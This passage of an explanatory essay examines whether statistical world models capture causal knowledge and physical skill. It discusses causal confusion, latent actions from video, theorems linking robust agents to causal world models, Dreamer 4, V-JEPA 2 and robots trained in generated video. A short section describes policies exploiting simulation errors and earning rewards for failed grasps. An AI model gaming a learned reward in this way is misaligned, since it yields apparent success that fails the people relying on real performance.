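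*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) explains that a model can be misled when the actor bases a decision on information the model doesn't have. For example, a car might record video and steering but no sound. Drivers who hear a siren pull over, and a few seconds later an ambulance passes. A network trained on these recordings may learn that pulling over makes ambulances appear. Similarly, players of platform games may act on something they remember from earlier in the level that the first Genie's short memory no longer held.

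A model can even create this problem itself by skipping steps. In an example from Rezende and colleagues, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1 point, hugging the grizzly loses half a point, and running away earns nothing, so always hugging earns 0.25 on average. Suppose that in the agent's past experience it hugged 90 per cent of the teddies and 10 per cent of the grizzlies. A model that predicts reward from the actions alone, ignoring the bear, will value "visit the forest, then hug" at 0.85. If staying at home earns 0.6, the agent will wrongly choose the forest, where even a perfect player averages only 0.5. A model that generates each observation avoids this mistake, because it generates the bear before predicting the result of the hug.

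The third condition fails when people always do the same thing in the same situation. If every driver in the data brakes at red lights, a network can predict the next frame without using the pedal inputs. *AnyGoal* (2026) warns that a model trained this way may ignore the action it receives and predict the usual behaviour. If the input action is to accelerate at a red light, the model might still show the car stopping.

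*Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that a sequence model that both predicts and acts can also mistake its own actions for evidence. If the driving network itself pulls over, it may then predict that an ambulance is coming, because people in its training data pulled over when one was. The problem doesn't arise without hidden factors such as the approaching ambulance.

These are problems with the data, and better data can fix them. Developers can record what the actor perceived, or have the actor choose some actions at random. Yu constructs a set of simple environments in which no amount of observation is enough to guarantee the best choice, but one informative intervention is.

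### Actions inferred from video

The first Genie had no recorded actions, so it inferred eight codes from the changes between frames. Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept its meaning from one scene to another, so a person could learn them like the buttons on a new controller. Oh describes these codes as abstract factors that influence the scene and don't correspond to physical actions.

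However, each code partly describes the outcome. If Genie's method were applied to the lamp clips, which show no people, one code might come to mean "the lamp lights and the ball drops". Choosing it would produce both events, whichever explanation was true. Another code might mean "the lamp lights and the ball stays". Choosing that one would show a lit lamp and a motionless ball, even if switching on the real lamp would make the ball drop nine times in ten. The player intervenes in the generated world by choosing a code, but the training data contain no record of anyone setting the lamp.

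Bruce and colleagues measured control by comparing the real frame with one set of frames generated from the inferred codes and another generated from random codes. A bigger difference between the two comparisons counts as more control. This shows that the codes affect the output, but not that their effects are correct. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to interventions among the abilities that distinguish world models from ordinary predictors. That is a reasonable minimum standard, but it has the same limitation, because a model could respond to every button and get every effect wrong.

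Platform games suit the method because much of what changes on the screen comes from the player's buttons. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, show why this matters. They replaced the neural networks with simple linear maps, and assumed that

next observation = current observation + effect of the action + everything else.

If the changes caused by the agent and those caused by anything else are both unrelated to the current observation, training the model amounts to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore captures the largest changes, whatever causes them. If only the agent causes change and the code has enough room, it captures the effect of the action completely. But if the traffic behind a robot varies more than the robot's arm, the code mainly describes the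 traffic.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the method works better when the people or machines in the recordings act more randomly. An expert's actions depend closely on the scene, so the two are harder to separate. The Manhattan taxi models likewise learned a better map from random routes than from the shortest ones.

Researchers have made progress on the problem. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) reports that a small number of true action labels improves results when irrelevant things move in the video. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) describes a method that reduces the codes' response to artificial camera shifts by a factor of 3.6 to 8.3. But even a perfectly inferred action only shows what someone did. That person may have acted on something that isn't in the model's input,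 as the driver who heard the siren did.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Supporters might hope that training on enough different situations will force a system to learn causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove something close to the converse, that a system which copes well with enough changes must already have learned them. Their theorem assumes the following:

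- The environment consists of finitely many variables connected by cause and effect, without loops, and includes all their common causes.
- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't change the parts of the environment that its score depends on. Forecasting is an example.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent makes the best decision after any local intervention on any variable, or any random mixture of such interventions, when told which has occurred. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it at some value.

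Someone who knows how such an agent is scored can use its decisions to work out the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects the score. Exceptions occur only in very precisely tuned environments.

The lamp example shows how this is possible. Suppose an agent has to guess whether the ball will drop, without seeing the lamp. It learns that someone will switch the lamp on with probability p, and will otherwise hold the ball in place. If the lamp causes the drop, the ball drops with probability 0.9p, so the agent should guess "drop" once p exceeds about 56 per cent. If a timer causes it, the probability is 0.5p, and the agent should never guess "drop" for any p below 100 per cent. The value of p at which the agent changes its guess therefore reveals whether it knows that the lamp causes the drop.

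Richens and Everitt extend the result to agents that are slightly worse than perfect. For these agents, errors in the recovered causal model grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall in performance. Richens and Everitt also show that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

The theorem helps the case that knowledge can be represented statistically, because it applies however the agent works inside. If a purely statistical system were robust in this sense, critics could not say that it lacked causal knowledge and needed a separate component to supply it. The causal model might still be implicit, since the theorem shows that one can be extracted from the agent's decisions but leaves open whether the network contains anything like a diagram of causes.

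The theorem doesn't show that training on video produces such a system. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one, so the lamp clips are still ambiguous. A video generator also doesn't make the kind of decisions the theorem describes, and Kang and colleagues' models failed when balls moved at unfamiliar speeds. The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose actions change the world they are scored on, and world models are built mainly for such agents. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to them, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue goals.

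The requirement is also extremely strong. No one has tested an agent on every local change to every variable in a kitchen. Agents that withstand fewer changes probably reveal less causal knowledge, as Richens and Everitt acknowledge. Researchers should therefore test a world model on many interventions and credit it with knowledge of the causes those tests cover.

### What would have happened

Suppose trials have shown that the lamp does cause the drop. The ball drops 90 per cent of the time when someone switches the lamp on and 10 per cent when someone keeps it off. Today the lamp was off, but the ball dropped. Would the ball have dropped if the lamp had been on?

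Today the ball dropped with the lamp off, and the trials can't show whether it would also have dropped with the lamp on. One possibility is that the catch is loose in 10 per cent of cases, so that the ball always drops, and jammed in another 10 per cent, so that it never drops. In the remaining 80 per cent, the ball drops only if the lamp is on. If so, the catch was loose today, and the ball would certainly have dropped with the lamp on. Another possibility is that the ball normally drops only if the lamp is on, but a wiring fault reverses this in 10 per cent of cases. If so, the wiring was faulty today, and the ball certainly wouldn't have dropped with the lamp on. Under both mechanisms, the ball drops in 90 per cent of trials with the lamp on and 10 per cent with it off, so more trials wouldn't distinguish them.

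If the ball had followed the lamp every time, the trials would have settled the question. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a system like this as one of the rare exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that statistical evidence could never verify that a system is one.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that counterfactuals, unlike most questions about interventions, are about something that has already happened. This can change the answer a great deal. In the medical example, 25 per cent of the population would survive if everyone took the drug, but only about 2 per cent of those who died without it would have survived if they had taken it, because most of them had no resistance.

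*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists abduction, action and prediction as the three steps for answering a counterfactual question with a causal model. The first step infers the hidden conditions from what happened, the second changes the variable in question, and the third predicts the result under the same hidden conditions. An ordinary rollout omits the first step. It would start from the frames before the drop, switch on the lamp and draw new random outcomes, so the ball would drop in about 90 per cent of rollouts. The correct probability is 100 per cent if the catch was loose and zero if the wiring was faulty.

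Supporters can reply that a world model's input includes more than a lamp and a ball. If the camera shows the loose catch, a good latent state will include it, and the model can rerun the scene from that state with the lamp on. This is a good reply when the relevant conditions are visible. It could work even better in a generated world, because the developers can save the state and the random numbers and change only the action. The result is the true counterfactual for the generated world, but it applies to the real world only if the model's state and randomness correspond to the real hidden conditions.

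*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes video generators such as Sora and Veo for producing one fixed course of events, with no control for exploring alternatives. Genie 3 offers some control by letting users type "promptable events", such as a change in the weather, into a running world. Google DeepMind presents these events as a source of "what if" scenarios for training agents.

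These events concern what happens next, so on Pearl's scale they are at most interventions. They may not even be that, because a model can treat the text as a description of the scene rather than as a change made from outside. A simple test would be to add the event "everyone opens an umbrella" to a sunny street. A model that treats the umbrellas as an observation may add rain, since umbrellas in videos usually appear with rain, while one that treats them as an intervention should keep the sky clear.

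Even a promptable event that passed this test would not be enough to answer a counterfactual question. If a user prompts for rain, the model generates a plausible continuation from the present. To determine whether yesterday's picnic would have gone ahead without the rain, the model would have to keep everything else about yesterday the same. Varied, plausible continuations may well be enough to train a robot to cope with surprises. But to decide whether the robot's nudge broke a glass that was already sliding off the table, someone would have to rerun the same slide without the nudge.

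## Whether a predictive model captures skill

A model that correctly predicted whether the robot's nudge would break the glass still wouldn't be able to pick one up. In chess, too, predicting what a move will do is different from playing well. Someone who learns the rules in an afternoon can say what position will follow any legal move, but they will still lose to a practised player. The chess program Leela started from the same rules and became stronger than any person by playing millions of games against itself and adjusting its parameters to the results. So fitting parameters to data can produce skill at chess, but this leaves open whether it can also produce bodily skills.

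### Knowing how and knowing that

In the 1940s the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. His main argument is a regress. If acting skilfully always required first consulting a fact about the right way to act, people would also need skill to pick the fact that fits the situation. They would then have to consult another fact to do that, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that skill consists in dispositions to act well in varied circumstances rather than in knowledge of facts.

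If Ryle is right that skill is a disposition to act, a system could make any number of correct predictions about cups and still be unable to lift one. But a map from histories to action probabilities is such a disposition, so Ryle's view doesn't rule out a statistical account of skill. It places the skill in the policy, the part of a system that chooses actions, rather than in the world model.

In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. On their account, someone knows how to ride a bicycle if they know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride. Skill is then knowledge of a fact, which seems easier for a world model to capture. However, a spectator can watch a cyclist, know that *that* is a way to ride, and still be unable to do it. So Stanley and Williamson add that the rider must think of the method under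 a "practical mode of presentation", roughly from the point of view of someone doing it. This brings back much of what Ryle meant by know-how. On either view, to capture skill, a world model has to connect its predictions to movements that the system can carry out in time.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. A cyclist taking a bend has to lean at an angle whose tangent is v²/gr, where v is the speed, r is the radius of the bend and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 10 metres per second squared. On a bend with a radius of 10 metres, that is a lean of 14 degrees at 5 metres per second and 45 degrees at 10. Few cyclists know the formula, and those who learn it don't ride any better. This is a good reason to doubt that a manual could contain the skill, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a network could, because a network's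 parameters, unlike a manual's contents, aren't statements.

### Rules and learned networks

In their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, used similar ideas to criticize the AI of their day. Most researchers had been writing knowledge into programs as facts and rules. The brothers suggested that everyday understanding may be know-how rather than a theory, and described know-how as "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases".

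Their example is common-sense physics. People who tried to write it down produced either statements that nobody could apply without more common sense or formulas too complex for a child's mind. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may simply learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them in typical ways. The child's understanding need not contain abstract laws just because physicists can use such laws to describe the same liquids.

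This is a strong argument against rule books, but it also nearly describes how a neural network learns, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus recognized. They thought the symbolic approach was failing because it assumed that every domain has a theory, and they pointed out that neural networks don't depend on that assumption. So critics who cite Hubert Dreyfus against machine skill in general are using an argument that applies mostly to symbolic systems. The argument also casts some doubt on the supporters' premise that good prediction requires a model of whatever produces the data. If a child copes with water using countless special cases, a network could do the same, and the bag of heuristics in Othello-GPT seems rather similar.

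Dreyfus and Dreyfus had a separate worry about networks. A network has to extend what it learned to new cases of the same type, but what counts as the same type depends on the standard used to sort them. If the network produces an unexpected answer, one can say that it failed to generalise, or equally well that it sorted cases by a different standard. Kang and colleagues' video model, which turned a blue ball into a square, went by colour where a person would have gone by shape. Designers can rule out such generalisations in advance, but the network then reflects their sense of what is relevant to that one task. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspect that to share people's sense of relevance more widely, a network might need human desires and emotions, and a body that moves and gets injured as ours do.

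They identified a real problem, but their solution seems too drastic. Physical tasks have their own standard of success, because the cup ends up either in the hand or on the floor. A network that groups cups in the wrong way will drop some of them, and training on the results can correct it even if it has no emotions. Language models have also learned much of people's sense of relevance from text, without a body. The worry still applies to skills whose standard is other people's reactions, such as comforting a child, and to out-of-distribution cases, where the network has to generalise before any result can correct it.

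### Why skill resists words

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, to explain why practical knowledge is so hard to state. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has applied, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Cheng argues that no list of if-then rules could capture such knowledge, however long, because the rules are discrete while the variables are continuous and each one depends on all the others. The usual explanation is only that there are too many conditions to list.

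The bicycle formula weakens this argument. Lean, speed and radius are continuous and depend on one another, yet one line of algebra relates them exactly. If-then rules are more limited than algebra, but even they can approximate a continuous relationship as closely as anyone likes, and a trained network runs on a digital computer as a very long list of discrete operations. Coupling would therefore make written rules for butchery unreadable, but not impossible. Cheng's broader argument has a similar gap. Cheng infers from the failure of 1980s expert systems, which ran on hand-written rules, that whatever language models do better can't be put into rules. But that failure shows only that the rules people managed to write weren't good enough.

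The rest of the argument still supports the view that skill can be represented statistically. A model's parameters can store relationships that no apprentice could use if they were written down, and Cheng notes that robots have become dexterous through trial and error and imitation, not by following rules that engineers wrote out.

A model can behave as if it had stored a relationship without having stored it, though. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) draws this distinction using the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge, which requires an internal structure that causes the behaviour. A network that sorts cats from dogs correctly conforms both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, and its behaviour on ordinary pictures can't show which rule, if either, guides it. Budding's main evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited a language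 model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then also mentioned the Brandenburg Gate when it gave directions to the tower. The experiment concerns a fact, not a skill, but the same kind of test could apply to a robot's grip.

Benjamin Spiegel argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that such skills need a body. Two people can play Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor or wash dishes that way. Othello is made of symbols, so a list of moves contains the complete game, whereas a description of a floor leaves out much of what sweeping requires. Spiegel wants researchers to build systems around interaction with their surroundings, instead of joining separate models of text, images and actions and hoping that physical competence will follow. Large models of text and images succeeded because huge stores of such data already existed, but there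 is no comparable store of bodily experience.

This is an objection to a source of data. Spiegel does not object to statistical models as such, and even thinks the discovery of universal function approximators solved the hardest mathematical part of the problem. So it matters how much bodily experience a system still needs after training on a lot of video.

### Diamonds from recorded play

To get a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make tools, use those tools to get materials for better ones, and then find the diamond underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues' earlier Dreamer agent learned to find diamonds by playing the game for up to 100 million steps. Their later agent, Dreamer 4, didn't play the game during training. It had only 2,541 hours of recordings by paid players, including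 their actions and markers for events such as obtaining an item.

Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video from past frames and actions. It then learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict when a task would count as done. Finally, it practised on continuations it generated from recorded moments. It scored each continuation with the learned reward and made actions more likely if they had turned out better than expected. A penalty kept its behaviour close to what it had imitated.

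The researchers then tested the agent in the actual game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and obtained a diamond in seven episodes (0.7 per cent). An agent built on Gemma 3, a model trained on a broad range of images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, which had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video labelled with inferred actions, rarely got beyond making sticks.

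Seven diamonds show that the agent can obtain one, but they don't show much skill, since only about one in 40 episodes that reached the iron pickaxe went on to a diamond. A fixed sequence of prompts also set which item the agent pursued next, so the researchers supplied the overall plan. The iron pickaxe is better evidence of skill. Imitation worked better when it started from the world model's internal states than from Gemma 3, which suggests that learning to predict had produced something useful for acting. Practice in the generated game then improved on imitation, especially for the harder items.

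To test how much experience of acting a model needs, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. The model got 85 per cent of the benefit of having every action on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. In a second test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscapes. The model still got 76 to 80 per cent of the benefit in two regions that look completely different and that it had seen only in video without actions. At least in a game, then, a model can get most of the knowledge from watching, and needs only a small amount of recorded action to connect that knowledge to the controls.

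### A robot arm that plans

V-JEPA 2 tests the same idea on physical objects. Assran and colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained its action predictor on under 62 hours of data from a robot arm. Without further training, they used it to control arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the data.

The robot receives a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a certain place. It considers 800 possible movements, predicts the latent code that would follow each one, and compares these with the code of the photograph. It then samples new movements close to the best ones. After ten rounds it carries out the winner, takes a new picture and starts again. The comparison system, Octo, had learned to imitate recordings of robots, of which it had seen over a million. Each figure for the objects covers 20 attempts:

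| Task | V-JEPA 2, cup | V-JEPA 2, box | Octo, cup | Octo, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 65% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Move while holding the object | 75% | 75% | 15% | 70% |
| Pick up and place | 80% | 65% | 15% | 10% |

Both systems always managed to move the empty gripper to a given point. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing an object than at grasping one, even though picking up an object requires grasping it. This may be due to chance, since there were so few attempts, or to the help it received. For picking up and placing, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

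The model's predictions were fairly rough. In one test, the correct movement was ten centimetres to one side, but the model rated a movement of about five centimetres in that direction as best. This error did little harm because the robot looked again after every movement and corrected the remaining distance. A skill can therefore rely on a much less accurate model than passing the tests of physical laws would require, as long as feedback arrives quickly and mistakes are reversible. Pouring hot tea would leave less room for error because a spill cannot be undone.

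A score on V-JEPA's surprise tests is also weak evidence of these abilities. The video generator Cosmos nearly matched V-JEPA 2 on the simpler of those tests, but it failed every attempt to pick up and place an object when Assran and colleagues used it to plan in the same way. It took four minutes to choose each movement, so they could let it consider only 80 possibilities at a time.

### Robots that practise in generated video

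By the second half of 2026, several groups had applied Dreamer 4's approach to real robots. *WEVO* (November 2026) reports on a robot that must move its whole body while handling objects. After practice in a learned video model, the robot succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts over three tasks, compared with 48 per cent after further training directly on the hardware with the same real recordings. The video model had the advantage of supplying 480 additional practice runs without wearing out the robot.

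*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) describes a robot whose success rate over four tasks rose from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent after training that rewarded it when its actions matched the outcome its world model had predicted. The best rival, π0.5, which turns images and instructions directly into actions, reached 61.4 per cent. *GlanceWAM* (2026) is closer to Spiegel's concern about data. Its system was first trained on internet video, and its only robot data were 50 demonstrations per task. It still succeeded in 79.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 69.6 per cent for π0.5, which had trained on a large collection of robot data.

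None of these comparisons shows that a more accurate model of physics produces more skill, since the systems differ in several ways at once. *GroundedDream* (2026) comes closer because it kept the starting policy and the reward the same and changed only the world model in which the robot practised. One version of the model had extra training to make its physical dynamics more accurate. On four real tasks, practising in that version gave a success rate 12 percentage points higher than practising in the version without the extra training, and 20 points higher than not practising.

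*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that respond more faithfully to the robot's commands. Robots that practised in such a model had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than those that practised in a model trained on expert demonstrations. With 25 attempts per task, that is only three to six more successes, though the difference appeared on all four tasks.

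These studies used different robots and tasks, so their figures can't be compared directly. Together they are decent evidence that practice in a learned simulation can produce real physical skill, at least for tasks such as stacking cups and packing boxes.

### Success inside the model and outside it

Success in the simulation is much weaker evidence, as the tricks learned in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment showed. The same danger exists for robots. *ViTacWorld* (2026) tested policies both on a real robot and in a world model that predicts touch as well as vision. The two success rates had a correlation of 0.86 but differed by an average of 12 percentage points. Researchers can probably use a model like this to pick the better of two policies, but not to determine how often a robot will fail.

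The errors also tend to make a policy look better than it is. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other world models often show a failed grasp as a completed one, presumably because most recorded grasps succeed. A robot practising in such a model would earn rewards for bad grasps. If a policy actually succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts, the trend in the data implies that the model would show about 18 per cent. After training designed to correct this, the figure was about 9 per cent. The true outcomes came from a conventional physics simulator, so the comparison doesn't yet cover real objects.

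Accurate prediction seems to matter most in unfamiliar situations. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a system that predicts video along with its actions, so researchers can check its predictions at each step. In scenes that differed at random from its training, it succeeded in 85 per cent of the episodes where its predictions were most accurate and 27 per cent of those where they were least accurate. Failing could make the predictions worse, but even when the researchers judged accuracy by the first 100 steps alone, the system succeeded twice as often in episodes with good predictions. This is still a correlation, and some scenes may be harder both to predict and to act in.

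Good transfer also doesn't always mean that a model has good physics. In *WEVO*, practice in the learned video model transferred better than practice in a conventional simulator, even though a conventional simulator has physics programmed into it. The simulator's images didn't look enough like those from the robot's camera, so the video model may have done better mainly because its images were more realistic.

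### From skill back to a model

In these comparisons π0.5 did fairly well without predicting any video. Supporters may suspect that a system this capable has a model of its environment anyway, somewhere in its parameters. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, proves in 2025 that under certain conditions it must:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
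- The probabilities of what each action leads to don't change over time.
- The agent sees the complete state, has at least two actions, and never chooses at random.
- It can pursue goals made of several sub-goals in order, as well as goals of the form "achieve either this or that". For every such goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

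The proof uses an agent's choices to recover a probability. Suppose that pushing a cup from a certain spot lands it on a mat 70 per cent of the time. The agent must first turn left or right, then push the cup from that spot 100 times. If it turned left, it succeeds if the cup lands on the mat at most k times, and if it turned right, it succeeds if the cup lands there more than k times. A competent agent turns right when k is 20 and left when k is 90. A perfect agent switches when k reaches 70, so observing its first move for enough different values of k reveals the probability.

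If P is the true probability, the error of the recovered estimate is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For the cup, with P = 0.7, this gives:

| Sub-goals in sequence (n) | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Long goals matter much more than a low failure rate. An agent with only half the best possible chance of achieving goals with 1,001 sub-goals reveals more than a perfect agent on goals with 101. Estimates for rare events can be poor. If the push breaks the cup once in 1,000 times, then with 101 sub-goals and δ = 0.2, the estimated probability can be off by as much as 0.005, five times the true probability. So an agent can be very capable by this standard and know almost nothing about breakages.

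Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

The guarantee does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state next, but not how likely that action is to succeed. It would make the same choice whether its best action landed a cup on the mat 90 per cent of the time or 9 per cent, provided that every alternative was worse. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of any transition probability from the behaviour of a perfect agent of this kind. Some human skills may be like this. Keeping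 a car in its lane, for example, seems to take mostly quick corrections in response to what the driver sees.

The theorem also assumed that the agent sees everything, which no robot does. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this condition and allows random choices, as long as δ is below one half. The extension is of limited help because its goals refer to the real state, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has. The goals also have no time limit, so after the first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might fail if speed counted, and that an agent whose goals concerned only what it observes might not need to know the underlying world.

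Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that skill implies a model, like the 2024 result about causal models. If a system can meet long and varied goals, we can conclude that its behaviour contains a model of the environment. Supporters who point to Genie 3 need the converse, that a good model implies skill, and no theorem about capable agents can establish that. Richens and colleagues also say that they prove only that the model exists. They don't show that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

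A program with an exact predictive model, a clear goal and unlimited time could act skilfully by comparing every possible sequence of actions and choosing the best. But five possible actions at each of 20 steps already give about 95 trillion sequences. V-JEPA 2 kept the search small by looking only one movement ahead, and it still needed 16 seconds per movement. A glass that slides off a table 80 centimetres high hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, so someone who catches it has no time to search and must rely on earlier practice. Dreamer 4 also practised in advance. Its world model stayed fixed during that stage, so what it gained was stored in the parameters of its policy.
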